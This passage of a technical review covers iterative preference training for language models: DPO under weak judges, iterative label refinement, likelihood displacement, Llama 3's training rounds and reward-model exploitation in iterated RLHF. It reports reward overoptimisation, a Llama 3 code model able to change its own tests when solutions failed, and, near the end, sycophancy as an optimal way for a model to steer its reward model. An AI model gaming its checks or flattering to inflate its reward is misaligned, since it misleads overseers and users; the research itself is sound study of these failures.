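The measurements follow the same pattern. Ye and colleagues ran four rounds on GSM8K with values of beta from 0.01 to 10. With the oracle, smaller values gave better results. With the weak judge, small values lowered accuracy, and only a narrow range of larger ones improved it. Results with a judge that was half oracle and half weak model fell in between. With the oracle, students that moved further from their starting point generally improved more, so a strong pull toward that point limited their improvement.

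They attribute DPO's failure to overoptimisation, and the way the results vary with beta and the judge supports this. The failure is milder than "collapse" suggests, at least at the settings they chose for their main comparison, where the student lost a point or two over several rounds.

### Correcting the examples instead

ILR starts from the examples that the student first imitated. Each round has five steps.

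1. Split the examples into two equal halves.
2. Train two copies of the base model, one on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it was *not* trained on.
4. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing example. In the experiments with small-model judges, new answers that hardly differed from the old ones, such as solutions with the same final number, did not count.
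5. Where the judge prefers the new answer, put it in place of the old one, but replace no more than 15% of the examples. If the judge prefers more than that, take the ones it is most confident about.

A fresh copy of the base model then learns to imitate the corrected examples. The next round starts from those examples and again trains its models from the base, so an earlier model's mistakes can carry over only if they are still in the data.

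The split in the first step matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in answers it has memorised. On prompts it hasn't seen, it is more likely to do better than its training data.

ILR also limits the harm from a wrong verdict. If the judge accepts a bad answer, the dataset gains one bad example. That example carries no more weight than any other, and a later round may replace it. A model trained to imitate the dataset at worst reproduces its share of errors. In DPO, a consistent error by the judge can push the model well beyond anything in the data, as in the example with beta at 0.1.

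Ye and colleagues write that the examples will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. That is roughly right at the beginning, but the true threshold moves. Let $u$ be the number of prompts where the existing example is wrong and the new answer right, and $v$ the number where it is the other way round. Ignoring the cap, a judge that is right with probability $q$ in both cases changes the number of correct examples by

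$$qu - (1-q)v$$

which is positive only if $q > v/(u+v)$. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time. With $u = 200$ and $v = 150$, it adds 120 correct examples and removes 60. After some rounds the examples have improved and may be better than the new answers, so that $u$ is 100 and $v$ is 200. The same judge now adds 60 correct examples and removes 80. A judge would need to be right two-thirds of the time just to keep the dataset from getting worse. Taking only the most confident verdicts should delay this point, but a weak judge would probably still bring the improvement to an end eventually. In the table, ILR's accuracy slipped in the fourth round, though by too little to tell whether this was the reason.

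With the oracle as judge, the examples became about as accurate as a student trained on correct answers, or more so. When the researchers left out the judge and replaced a share of the examples with new answers in each round, the student got worse on every task and did much worse than with a judge that was often wrong. The decline is a little surprising, because students had outperformed their examples on new prompts. Ye and colleagues suggest that it may be model collapse caused by training on unchecked output.

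Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to doubt that a model can correct its own examples unaided. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, they analyse a method in which a strong model reads a weak model's answers and writes new ones, with no judge to compare them. They assume that the strong model already knows several ways of responding and uses the weak answers to guess which is wanted. If it sometimes guesses wrong, some of its new answers will follow the wrong approach, and relabelling more prompts does not remove this error. The proof does not cover ILR, because ILR's judge supplies information that this method lacks. But that judge can only choose between two answers, so it cannot correct an error that both share.

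ILR also has drawbacks. Each round trains two new models to write answers and a third to obtain a finished student. The cap on replacements also needs some adjustment. On GSM8K, a cap of 5% improved the examples too slowly, and caps of 20% or 30% made progress less steady.

Ye and colleagues suggest that ILR may remain useful for more capable models, because it helped the 70B student more than the 7B student on GSM8K. But the 70B student also had a better supervisor, with 7 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a more capable student from that of a better supervisor.

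The idea of revising labels as a model improves has since spread to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes a framework that reassesses weak labels during training or between rounds, then keeps, reweights or replaces them.

### Hurried people

Small models may not make the same mistakes as people, so the researchers also hired online workers. The workers answered 1,000 everyday instructions. They had one to two minutes for each and could not look anything up. Their answers were mostly shorter than GPT-4's, and some were wrong. One worker, asked to explain the concept of random forest, described a forest that does not appear on maps. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B on these answers, then ran two rounds of DPO and two of ILR, this time with a cap of 10%. For each method, the workers made 1,000 comparisons per round, with at most a minute per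 comparison.

ILR improved the student's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, in both rounds and finished ahead of DPO. DPO improved quickly in the first round and then levelled off when beta was small, and improved slowly when beta was large. This comparison is not quite even, because the workers judged only answers from the model trained with beta at 0.1, and the researchers reused those judgements for the other values. In the second round, the models trained with other values were learning from answers they had not written.

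DPO helped here, unlike in most of the experiments with small models. The results most resembled those with bad examples and a *good* judge, and Ye and colleagues conclude that people can compare everyday answers fairly well even in a hurry. The human study therefore supports ILR as a way to repair bad examples, but it provides little evidence about what happens when people cannot tell which answer is better.

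The workers also replaced fewer human answers in the second round. Perhaps the model's new answers were no longer clearly better, or perhaps they had become harder to judge. The second possibility would be more worrying for very capable models, because the method would stall while mistakes remained.

### Weak judges that seem good enough

Other researchers have found that very weak judges can work well with DPO. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on part of the human preferences in HH-RLHF and had it label the remaining pairs. Students trained on its labels scored slightly higher than students trained on the human labels for the same pairs. For a student with 13 billion parameters, the average score from a separate reward model was 6.91 with OPT-125M's labels and 6.69 with the human labels.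 Better judges hardly helped, and a student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 with OPT-125M as its judge, 4.91 with Llama 3 8B and 4.52 with GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on the human labels.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, add a way to discount doubtful labels. In their method, confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO), the weak judge gives each answer a score $s$, and the loss for each pair is multiplied by

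$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

If the judge scores the two answers almost equally, with a gap of 0.2, the pair gets a weight of 0.10. If the gap is 3, the weight is 0.91. The judges were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the students had 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. Afzali and colleagues measured how often a reward model preferred the student's answer after preference training to its answer before. In one test with a small OPT student, this rate was 70.3% for CW-PO with 20% of the human labels and 69.7% for ordinary DPO with all of them.

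CW-PO's advantage tended to shrink as students grew. On HH-RLHF, it beat human labels by 9.9 points with a 1.5B Qwen student but by only 1.8 points with a 14B one. With the 14B student, the judge's unweighted labels did slightly better than CW-PO. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

These findings conflict less with the failure of DPO under a weak judge than they seem to. Both papers used a single stage of preference training on answers from an existing dataset, so neither tested what happens when a student keeps producing new answers for the same weak judge. Their judges had also learned from human preferences in the same dataset. Human preferences between chat replies are noisy, so beating the human labels in HH-RLHF is much easier than matching the correct answers to mathematics problems.

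The scores themselves may also be a poor guide to label quality. When Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B by Tao and Li's method, its verdicts on HH-RLHF matched the human ones only 52.6% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Yet the 14B student trained on such labels scored 81.4%, against 78.8% with human labels. It can hardly have learned much about what people preferred in those pairs. More likely the weak judge has some consistent taste, perhaps a simple one, that the scoring reward model shares. A test with known answers would not reward that. (CW-PO trains its judges differently, and they matched people's verdicts 63% to 69% of the time.)

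Confidence weighting might still reduce the harm from a weak judge, but it may not be enough to make DPO better than ILR. In their human study, Ye and colleagues trained DPO on only the 30% of comparisons that the workers were most confident about, because that share had worked best in the first round, and ILR still did better. That test filtered comparisons by confidence, and Afzali and colleagues found that weighting worked better than filtering. Neither method can help with mistakes that a judge makes confidently.

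### Transferring a change instead of labels

Another approach is to align the weak model and teach the strong one to change in the same way. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, call this method WSPO. For each answer, they calculate how much the weak model's log-probability changed during its own preference training. They then train the strong model so that $\gamma$ times its change in log-probability matches the weak model's. In the ideal case, the strong model becomes

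$$\pi_{\text{strong}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{strong, before}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{weak, after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{weak, before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

This has the same form as Pan and colleagues' formula for delta learning, with the aligned weak model as the source of chosen answers and the unaligned one as the source of rejected answers. The strong model only has to learn how alignment changed the weak model's answers, rather than copy the answers themselves. Training needs a set of answers on which to measure that change, but no new comparisons or pairs.

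Zhu, He and colleagues used a 1.5B Qwen2 model to align a 7B one with WSPO. This raised the 7B model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%. The 1.5B model had learned from UltraFeedback, a large collection of preferences labelled by GPT-4. Because this supervision was good, the result does not show that WSPO works with bad labels.

Choosing $\gamma$ in WSPO poses a dilemma similar to the one over beta. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, a value that worked well in one of the experiments, WSPO trains the strong model toward ten times the weak model's change in log-probability. If alignment raised an answer's log-probability by 0.3 in the weak model, the target for the strong model is a rise of 3, which makes the answer about twenty times as likely before rescaling. The same tenfold scaling applies to anything the weak model learned by mistake.

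### How MACPO can succeed where DPO failed

MACPO uses the DPO loss with supervision from weak models, and its scores rose for three rounds. This is consistent with the failure of DPO under a weak judge, because the two studies get their labels in different ways. In MACPO, the chosen answer comes from a teacher trained on good answers and the rejected one from a model trained on bad answers. Some of these labels will be wrong, but the chosen answers are better on average, and no judge has to detect the difference. Ye and colleagues took both answers from the same student. Such answers are often close in quality, and the accuracy of the label depends on how well the weak judge can tell them apart.

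Lyu and colleagues ran something close to the second design. Their RLAIF baseline, in which a small teacher graded answers for DPO, scored better than plain imitation, so the weak judge was of some use. It scored well below MACPO, which labels answers by their source.

The two studies also measure success differently. MACPO's main scores come from a reward model, which may favour longer or more detailed replies, while answers on GSM8K and BIRD are either right or wrong. MACPO might look less impressive if its answers were marked that way. But the difference in measurement probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because DPO also did worse than ILR on SaferPaca, where GPT-4o judged the answers.

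In both MACPO and ILR, the good answers improve between rounds, because MACPO trains its teachers further and ILR corrects its examples. But MACPO starts each round from the previous student, while ILR goes back to the base model. If MACPO's gains are real, restarting from the base model is not always necessary, though it may matter more when the student has learned many mistakes from its first examples.

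To compare MACPO and ILR directly, someone would need to run both on a task with known answers, using the same weak models. Until then, the choice probably depends on what a developer has. A developer with two sources of answers that clearly differ in quality can label the answers by source and avoid relying on a weak judge. If the developer has only a weak judge and a set of doubtful examples, the evidence favours using the judge to correct the examples.

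## Iterative reasoning training and Llama 3: keeping preferred answers likely

Even with a perfect judge, DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. This failure, called likelihood displacement, is more worrying over several rounds, since each round usually starts from the previous round's model. A common remedy, used in MACPO, is to add a loss term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. Researchers at Meta used such a term in a study of mathematical reasoning and again in training Llama 3.

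### Why preferred answers lose probability

Likelihood displacement can happen because a model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so a change that separates two answers also affects others that resemble them. If the model stored every answer separately, each DPO step would raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's, and the chosen answer could only become more likely.

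A model with a single parameter $\theta$ is enough to show the problem. It chooses between "Never", "No" and "Yes", giving each a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta f)$, where $f$ is −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". At $\theta = 0$, all three are equally likely. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases $\theta$, because "No" has the higher $f$. When $\theta$ reaches 1, "Never" has fallen from 33% to 4%, as intended, but "No" has also fallen to 11%, and "Yes" has risen to 84%. Razin and colleagues' experiment with the same words often ended in a similar way.

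When answers are longer, the chosen one can also become less likely because it often shares many words with the rejected one. Until the two answers diverge, the pushes to make one more likely and the other less likely cancel out. After that, the same words appear in slightly different contexts, and making a word less likely in the rejected answer can make it less likely in the chosen one too. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical analysis that attributes unstable training and falling confidence in the chosen answers to this interference.

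DPO also increasingly favors lowering the rejected answer's probability over raising the chosen answer's. Cutting a rejected answer's probability from 0.1% to 0.01% widens the gap between the two log-probabilities by 2.3, while adding the same 0.09 percentage points to a chosen answer at 10% widens it by only 0.009. This imbalance grows as the rejected answer becomes less likely, and log-probabilities have no lower bound.

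Pushing down a rare answer also has a side effect called the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three next tokens probabilities of 69%, 30% and 1%. One large gradient step against the 1% token (with a step size of 1, applied directly to the tokens' scores) changes these to about 77%, 23% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains probability, while the middle token loses it even though nothing in the data counts against it. After a chosen and a rejected answer diverge, there is no chosen token at the same position to offset this. Many such steps could concentrate probability on whatever the model was already most likely to write.

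### Adding a likelihood term

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 2 70B Chat on questions with known answers. In each round, the model wrote 20 or 30 solutions to every question, setting out its reasoning before giving a final answer. The researchers paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that did not, without checking the reasoning itself. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference. The loss was

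$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, is the weight of the added term. With $m$ as the DPO margin, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\Big[\beta\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)+\frac{\alpha}{n}\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \beta\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

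For a solution of 100 tokens and a beta of 0.1, training initially pushes the chosen solution up with a strength of 0.06 and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.05. When the margin reaches 2.2, these strengths have fallen to 0.02 and 0.01. The added term contributes 0.01 to the upward push in both cases, so it makes up a larger share late in training, when plain DPO would mostly be widening a margin that is already large.

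The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The last two columns are for comparison models trained for a single round with only one part of the loss.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Plain DPO | Imitating chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% | 61.8% | 65.2% |
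| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | – | 82.8% | 79.8% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | – | 12.4% | 16.8% |

The evidence for the added term is strongest on GSM8K, where plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely and the full loss improved accuracy almost three times as much. Training the model to imitate the chosen solutions before applying plain DPO did not help (60.3%), so imitation seems to matter during preference training itself. On the other two tests, plain DPO barely changed the probability of the chosen solutions, yet the added term still improved accuracy, so preventing displacement cannot be its only benefit. On MATH, imitation alone produced most of the first-round gain.

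Pang and colleagues ran plain DPO for only one round, so they did not test whether it gets worse with repetition. To check whether the extra round itself helped, rather than just more data, they doubled the number of pairs in a single round. This gave 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% after two rounds.

The gains shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth, partly because the model was making fewer mistakes to learn from. On the science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model often got all its attempts right. In the later rounds the researchers made its sampling more random, hoping for more wrong answers. Losing the training signal this way is benign, and new or harder questions might have restored it.

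Training also did more than make the model give its most common answer consistently. Before training, the most common answer among 32 attempts was correct on 70.7% of the GSM8K problems, so a model that had only learned to give that answer every time should have scored close to 70.7%. The final model scored 81.6% with a single answer per problem. The answer key used in training supplied information that a self-rewarding model doesn't have.

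Lv and colleagues propose a different remedy, a loss with separate terms for the two answers. If $a$ and $b$ are the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers since the reference, their loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-a}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{a}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{b})$$

For changes of +2 and −3, this comes to 1.21. For changes of −2 and −7, which DPO treats as equally good, it comes to 2.19. Lv and colleagues report that their method avoids DPO's late fall in the probability of chosen answers and does at least as well on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

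But the formula also limits how much a model can learn from a pair. The terms in $a$ are lowest when $e^a = 2$, so the loss favours making the chosen answer exactly twice as likely as under the reference. For an answer of several hundred tokens, that is a very small change. Updating the reference after each round would relax the limit.

### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta used the likelihood term on a much larger scale in Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training after pretraining. Each round worked roughly as follows.

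1. People held conversations with several recent models. At each turn, they compared answers from two different models and recorded how strongly they preferred one. They could also edit the better answer to improve it.
2. A reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far.
3. One of the best recent models wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best.
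4. The pretrained model learned to imitate these answers, along with other examples.
5. The resulting model went through DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons. The developers used only pairs in which the annotator had rated one answer "better" or "significantly better".

According to the paper, supervised training in each round starts again from the pretrained model, so the six rounds are not six successive DPO updates to the same parameters. The data carries over between rounds and improves as better models write it, much as in iterative label refinement. The developers also collected new human judgements in each round and made the prompts more complex as the model improved. Llama 3 is good evidence that repeated rounds can work with this much outside information, but we can learn little from it about how long a model can improve by relying on itself.

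An experiment with programming tasks bears more directly on that question. Code data written by a larger model greatly improved the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, but training the 405B version on its own code data did not help and sometimes made it worse. The developers then checked the model's solutions with automatic tools and by running tests, prompted it to revise those that failed, and kept only dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions failed at first but passed after revision. With this feedback, the developers could train over several rounds, and each improved model wrote better data for the next round. The checks were imperfect because the model wrote the tests itself and could change them when a solution failed.

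The developers also changed the DPO loss in two ways. They added the likelihood term, with a weight of 0.2, to keep chosen answers likely and correctly formatted. They also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss, including the marker that ends a message. That marker appears in both answers of a pair, so DPO would train the model to make it more likely after one answer and less likely after the other. When the loss included these tokens, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly, and the developers suspect that this conflicting training was the cause. That is plausible, because a model that has become less likely to produce the end marker will keep generating text after its answer is complete.

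At each stage, Meta averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings. This resembles the blended reference that helped Fu and Xue's small model, though Meta averaged the models themselves. The account of these measures does not include results without them, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

Not all later developers have repeated preference training this many times. Olmo 3, released more than a year after Llama 3, had only one round.

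### How much imitation is enough

In October 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues applied Pang and colleagues' loss to personal advice, where there is no answer key. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, they aimed to stop models from siding too readily with the user, and trained Qwen3-8B to consider others affected by the user's actions. For each question, a frozen copy of the model named three such people. The model in training wrote ten replies, some from those people's points of view, and the frozen copy judged whether the user and each of the three would accept each reply. Replies judged acceptable to everyone became the chosen answers, and replies judged unacceptable to at least one person became the rejected ones.

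The main measure is the endorsement rate, the share of replies that support the user's action among those that clearly support or criticise it. Human replies to the questions used for tuning had a rate of 52.7%, and the researchers wanted the model to match it. They tried several weights for the likelihood term.

| Weight of the likelihood term | Endorsement rate | Replies in the wrong voice |
|---|---|---|
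| 0 (plain DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 49.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The term accounts for most of the effect, but a model trained with a large weight on it sometimes replied as though it were a character in the user's story, for example by describing its own hurt feelings. The term trains the model to imitate everything about a chosen answer, and the model had written some of these answers from another person's point of view. Even at the weight the researchers chose, 0.5, this happened in 26.7% of replies to users who had said they intended to do harm. An extra round of training that favoured replies in an assistant's voice reduced this to 4.9%.

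On a separate set of advice questions, the endorsement rate was 83.4% after the first round, 70.1% after the second and 45.0% after the third. The aim was to match people's rate rather than reach zero, and the rate was still falling quickly when training stopped, so further rounds would probably have made the model too critical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect overoptimisation to cause this, because the approval of simulated people is only a substitute for good advice.

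The endorsement rate alone also doesn't show whether the model endorsed users less or criticised them more. On general advice, multiplying the rate by the number of replies that took a clear side gives about 126 endorsements and 25 criticisms after the first round, and about 126 endorsements and 154 criticisms after the third. The model learned to criticise more often there without endorsing users less often. On statements of harmful intent, endorsements did fall, from about 51 to 23.

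The likelihood term did not help with every kind of pair. In another experiment, the preferred replies were those that took the same side as a human reply to the same question. After three passes of plain DPO, the average loss had fallen to 0.0004 and the model ranked every training pair correctly, but it had not learned the intended behaviour. Its endorsement rate on new questions was 89.4%, up from 82.6% before training, and adding the likelihood term gave no better results.

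### The chosen answer as a warning sign

Developers can watch for displacement by tracking the probability of the chosen answers during training. Tang did this in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (June 2026), using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that handled simulated customer-service requests with software tools. Tang found points where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged. At each point, the action from the successful attempt became the chosen answer and the action from the failed attempt became the rejected answer, which gave 161 pairs. Tang then compared 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and training length, and gives details of three.

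| Training | Change in chosen answers' log-probability | Margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Effect on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Better on airline, retail and banking tasks |
| 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 150 steps, lower beta, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

The margin was largest in the worst run, and the share of correctly ranked pairs was almost the same in all three runs. Only the change in the chosen answers' probability indicated a problem. Tang reports that this change was the most useful indicator across all 16 runs.

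The untrained model completed only about six of the 97 banking tasks (a score of 0.062), so the fall to 0.01 is a loss of about five tasks. Tang was also comparing different training settings rather than successive rounds. Still, the only listed difference between the first two runs is 50 extra training steps, so displacement can appear well within one round.

### Repetition after one stage and over many rounds

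Degenerate text can also appear without many rounds of training. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with a version of constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Zhang first trained the model to imitate 10,000 of its revised answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Zhang then applied one stage of DPO on about 5,000 pairs of answers, using GPT-4o to select the less harmful answer in each pair.

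The trained model complied with 42% of harmful requests, compared with 71% for a version trained only to follow instructions. But it scored lower on MT-Bench (5.46 versus 6.05 out of 10), and some of its answers ended by repeating thanks, offers of further help and smiley faces at length.

Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the revised answers and concluded that the model had learned the habit from them, which would mean the damage began before DPO. Zhang also suggests that small models may be unable to improve themselves, but this goes beyond the evidence. Llama 3's developers were training a far larger model and also found excessive emojis and exclamation marks in their early data, which they dealt with by cleaning the data. They had also seen repeated endings when formatting tokens counted towards the DPO loss, which might partly explain Zhang's result. Zhang reports no results for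 the model between the two stages, so it is hard to say what DPO contributed.

Zhang, in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, later tried cleaning the data. GPT-4o-mini removed loops and emojis from the revised answers, and then from both answers in each preference pair. During DPO, the chosen answers became more likely and the entropy of the model's output fell only slightly, from 1.199 to 1.136. These are good signs, but Zhang did not report how often the finished model repeated itself, so it is unclear whether the cleaning worked.

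In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (September 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues reported clearer evidence that repetition can grow over rounds. They trained language models to reconstruct a short text from another model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. After supervised training, they ran up to six rounds of plain DPO, each using the previous round's model as both the starting point and the reference. The model being trained wrote eight reconstructions of each text. They scored each one on how well a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could use it to answer questions about the original, and on how many names and numbers matched.

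The table gives the average question-answering score, from 0 to 1, followed by the share of repetitive outputs. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats.

| Activations from | Reconstruction by | Before DPO | After round 1 | Selected round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.458; 0.6% | 0.511; 16.3% | 0.608; 28.4% (round 4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | 0.389; 1.5% | 0.472; 10.8% | 0.624; 36.6% (round 4) |
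| Mistral Small 24B | Mistral Small 24B | 0.473; 0.3% | 0.523; 30.1% | 0.587; 55.5% (round 4) |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen3 4B | 0.411; 0.5% | 0.503; 2.0% | 0.638; 30.3% (round 5) |

Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, after which the gains shrank while repetition kept growing. The models gave the same output for different texts in fewer than 1% of cases. Zhao and colleagues chose which round to use by its score on separate validation data, rather than automatically using the last round.

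The models cannot have learned this repetition just by imitating very repetitive answers, because the researchers excluded such answers from the chosen responses and allowed them only among the rejected ones. Milder repetition could have passed the filter, and the score did not penalise it if the text still answered the questions. The squeezing effect is another possible cause. These runs used the plain DPO loss, and adding a likelihood term might have helped. In a smaller test, replacing DPO with imitation of the chosen answers avoided the repetition but removed nearly all of the improvement in answering questions.

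The scores may overstate the progress, since the same Qwen model produced them in training and in testing. Zhao and colleagues also tested the Llama reconstructions on unfamiliar material, with GPT-4.1-mini or fixed rules as the grader. After four rounds of DPO, the score for identifying the intent of harmful requests had risen from 0.64 to 0.77. But on one-sentence medical summaries, the share of patients whose age was right to within two years fell from 49% to 27%. The share whose sex was right fell from 96% to 70%, no better than guessing without a reconstruction. The researchers note that the training scores rarely depended on such details.

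## Reward models that are exploited over repeated rounds

A likelihood term keeps preferred answers likely, but it doesn't help when the reward model scores wrong answers higher. Iterated RLHF is meant to improve the reward model during training. In each round, people compare the current language model's answers, and the reward model learns from these comparisons before the language model trains again.

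A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, and training tends to push the language model towards such answers if they happen to score well. This loop is attractive because new comparisons can correct the reward model's errors. The worry is that the language model also determines what the reward model learns from. The loop differs from self-rewarding training, where one model writes and grades the answers, and from DPO with a fixed weak judge, where the judge is never updated.

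### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds. Their simulated "gold" judge had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 410 million, and most of the proxies (the reward models trained on the gold judge's comparisons) had 70 million. The proxies were deliberately much smaller than the gold judge so that they would struggle to capture its preferences fully. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that reward models have the same difficulty with human preferences because those are so complex.

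They tracked both scores against the KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its starting point. It is the average increase since supervised training in the log-probability of the trained model's own answers. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the divergence passed about 200.

The researchers then compared three choices that a developer has to make in later rounds.

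| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | All so far; a fixed-size sample from every round; the latest only | All so far did best, especially at divergences of 50 to 200. The sample was slightly better than the latest only. |
| Reward used to train the language model | Latest reward model; mean or minimum of all the scores; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70M reward models. With 160M ones, the mean and minimum came close to the results from using all the data. |
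| Starting point of the language model | Supervised model; previous round's model; a blend | The supervised model was the most reliable. |

Using all the comparisons also meant using up to four times as many by the last round. Using the fixed-size sample, which had the same mixture of rounds, helped little, so the amount of data probably mattered more than its variety.

Whether a run recovered depended on which model each round started from. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the model with too little variety in its answers to improve. Blending the previous model with its own starting point gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

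This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' argument for moving the reference model forward each round, but that argument assumes an accurate reward. When the reward is inaccurate, restarting from an earlier model discards bad learned behaviors along with good ones. Llama 3's developers also made the two choices that worked best here. They trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted from an earlier model.

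Even the best combination left a small gap between proxy and gold scores after four rounds, and most methods improved little after the third. Average scores also did not show some of the disagreement. When the researchers compared the whole distribution of scores, proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high divergence in every round.

### The steering term

Restarting the language model and keeping old data both leave its training objective unchanged. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this objective is incomplete. They model the training loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the language model, with parameters $\theta$. The follower is the reward model, which learns from the leader's answers and ends up with the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that fit them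 best. The leader's goal is a high score from the reward model *after* retraining.

A change in $\theta$ affects that score in two ways. It changes the answers, and it changes the reward model, which now learns from different answers. Ordinary RLHF treats the reward model as fixed while the language model trains, so it counts only the first effect. Gauthier and colleagues show that counting both is the same as giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the reward

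$$\tilde r_\theta(x,y) = r_{\phi^*(\theta)}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g_r(\theta),\; \mathcal{I}^\theta(x,y)\big\rangle$$

The first term is the retrained reward model's score, and the second is the steering term. $\mathcal{I}^\theta(x,y)$ is how the reward model's parameters would shift if this answer counted slightly more in its training data. $\bar g_r(\theta)$ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the average score of the language model's current answers fastest. The steering term is positive if learning from this answer would raise that average and negative if it would lower it.

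An invented example shows what goes wrong without the second term. Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length $L$, in hundreds of words, and equals $6L - L^2$. The best length is 300 words, with a quality of 9. The reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a number $w$. If all the current answers have length $L$, retraining sets $w$ to $6 - L$, which gives them exactly the right score.

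At 300 words, $w$ is 3. The reward model would give a 400-word answer a score of 12, although its quality is only 8, so ordinary training makes the answers longer. Once they reach 400 words, retraining lowers $w$ to 2. The reward model then scores the current answers correctly again, but $w$ is still positive, so the answers keep growing. They stop growing at 600 words, where both $w$ and the quality are zero.

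The steering term prevents this. When the current answers have 300 words, the term for a 400-word answer is about −5.3. This lowers its reward from 12 to 6.7, below the 9 for a 300-word answer, so answers stay at the right length.

At 600 words, the proxy and true scores agree perfectly and further retraining changes nothing, but the answers are worthless. A shrinking gap between proxy and gold scores is therefore a good sign only if the gold score is also rising, as it was in Wolf and colleagues' best runs.

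### Why foresight should help, and when it might not

Gauthier and colleagues call the outcome of ordinary training "alignment collapse". In their main account, retraining on exploitative answers reinforces the errors they exploit. An appendix gives a slightly different account, in which the reward model may correct an error, but the language model has already shifted to answers that the reward model misjudges in some new way. The example above follows the second account.

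One reason to expect foresight to help is that training for a high score after retraining can amount to training for real quality. If a reward model learns by minimising squared error and can add a constant to all its scores, its errors on its training data average out to zero. Once it is retrained on the language model's current answers, its average score for them therefore equals their average true quality. With pairwise comparisons, this equality no longer holds exactly, because a constant added to every score cancels out.

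This argument holds only if the people who judge the answers are right. If they consistently overrate flattery, the retrained reward model will too, and a language model trained with foresight would be rewarded for encouraging the mistake. Gauthier and colleagues themselves call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a model that can steer its reward model into overrating it, which is in tension with their description of foresight as naturally self-correcting.

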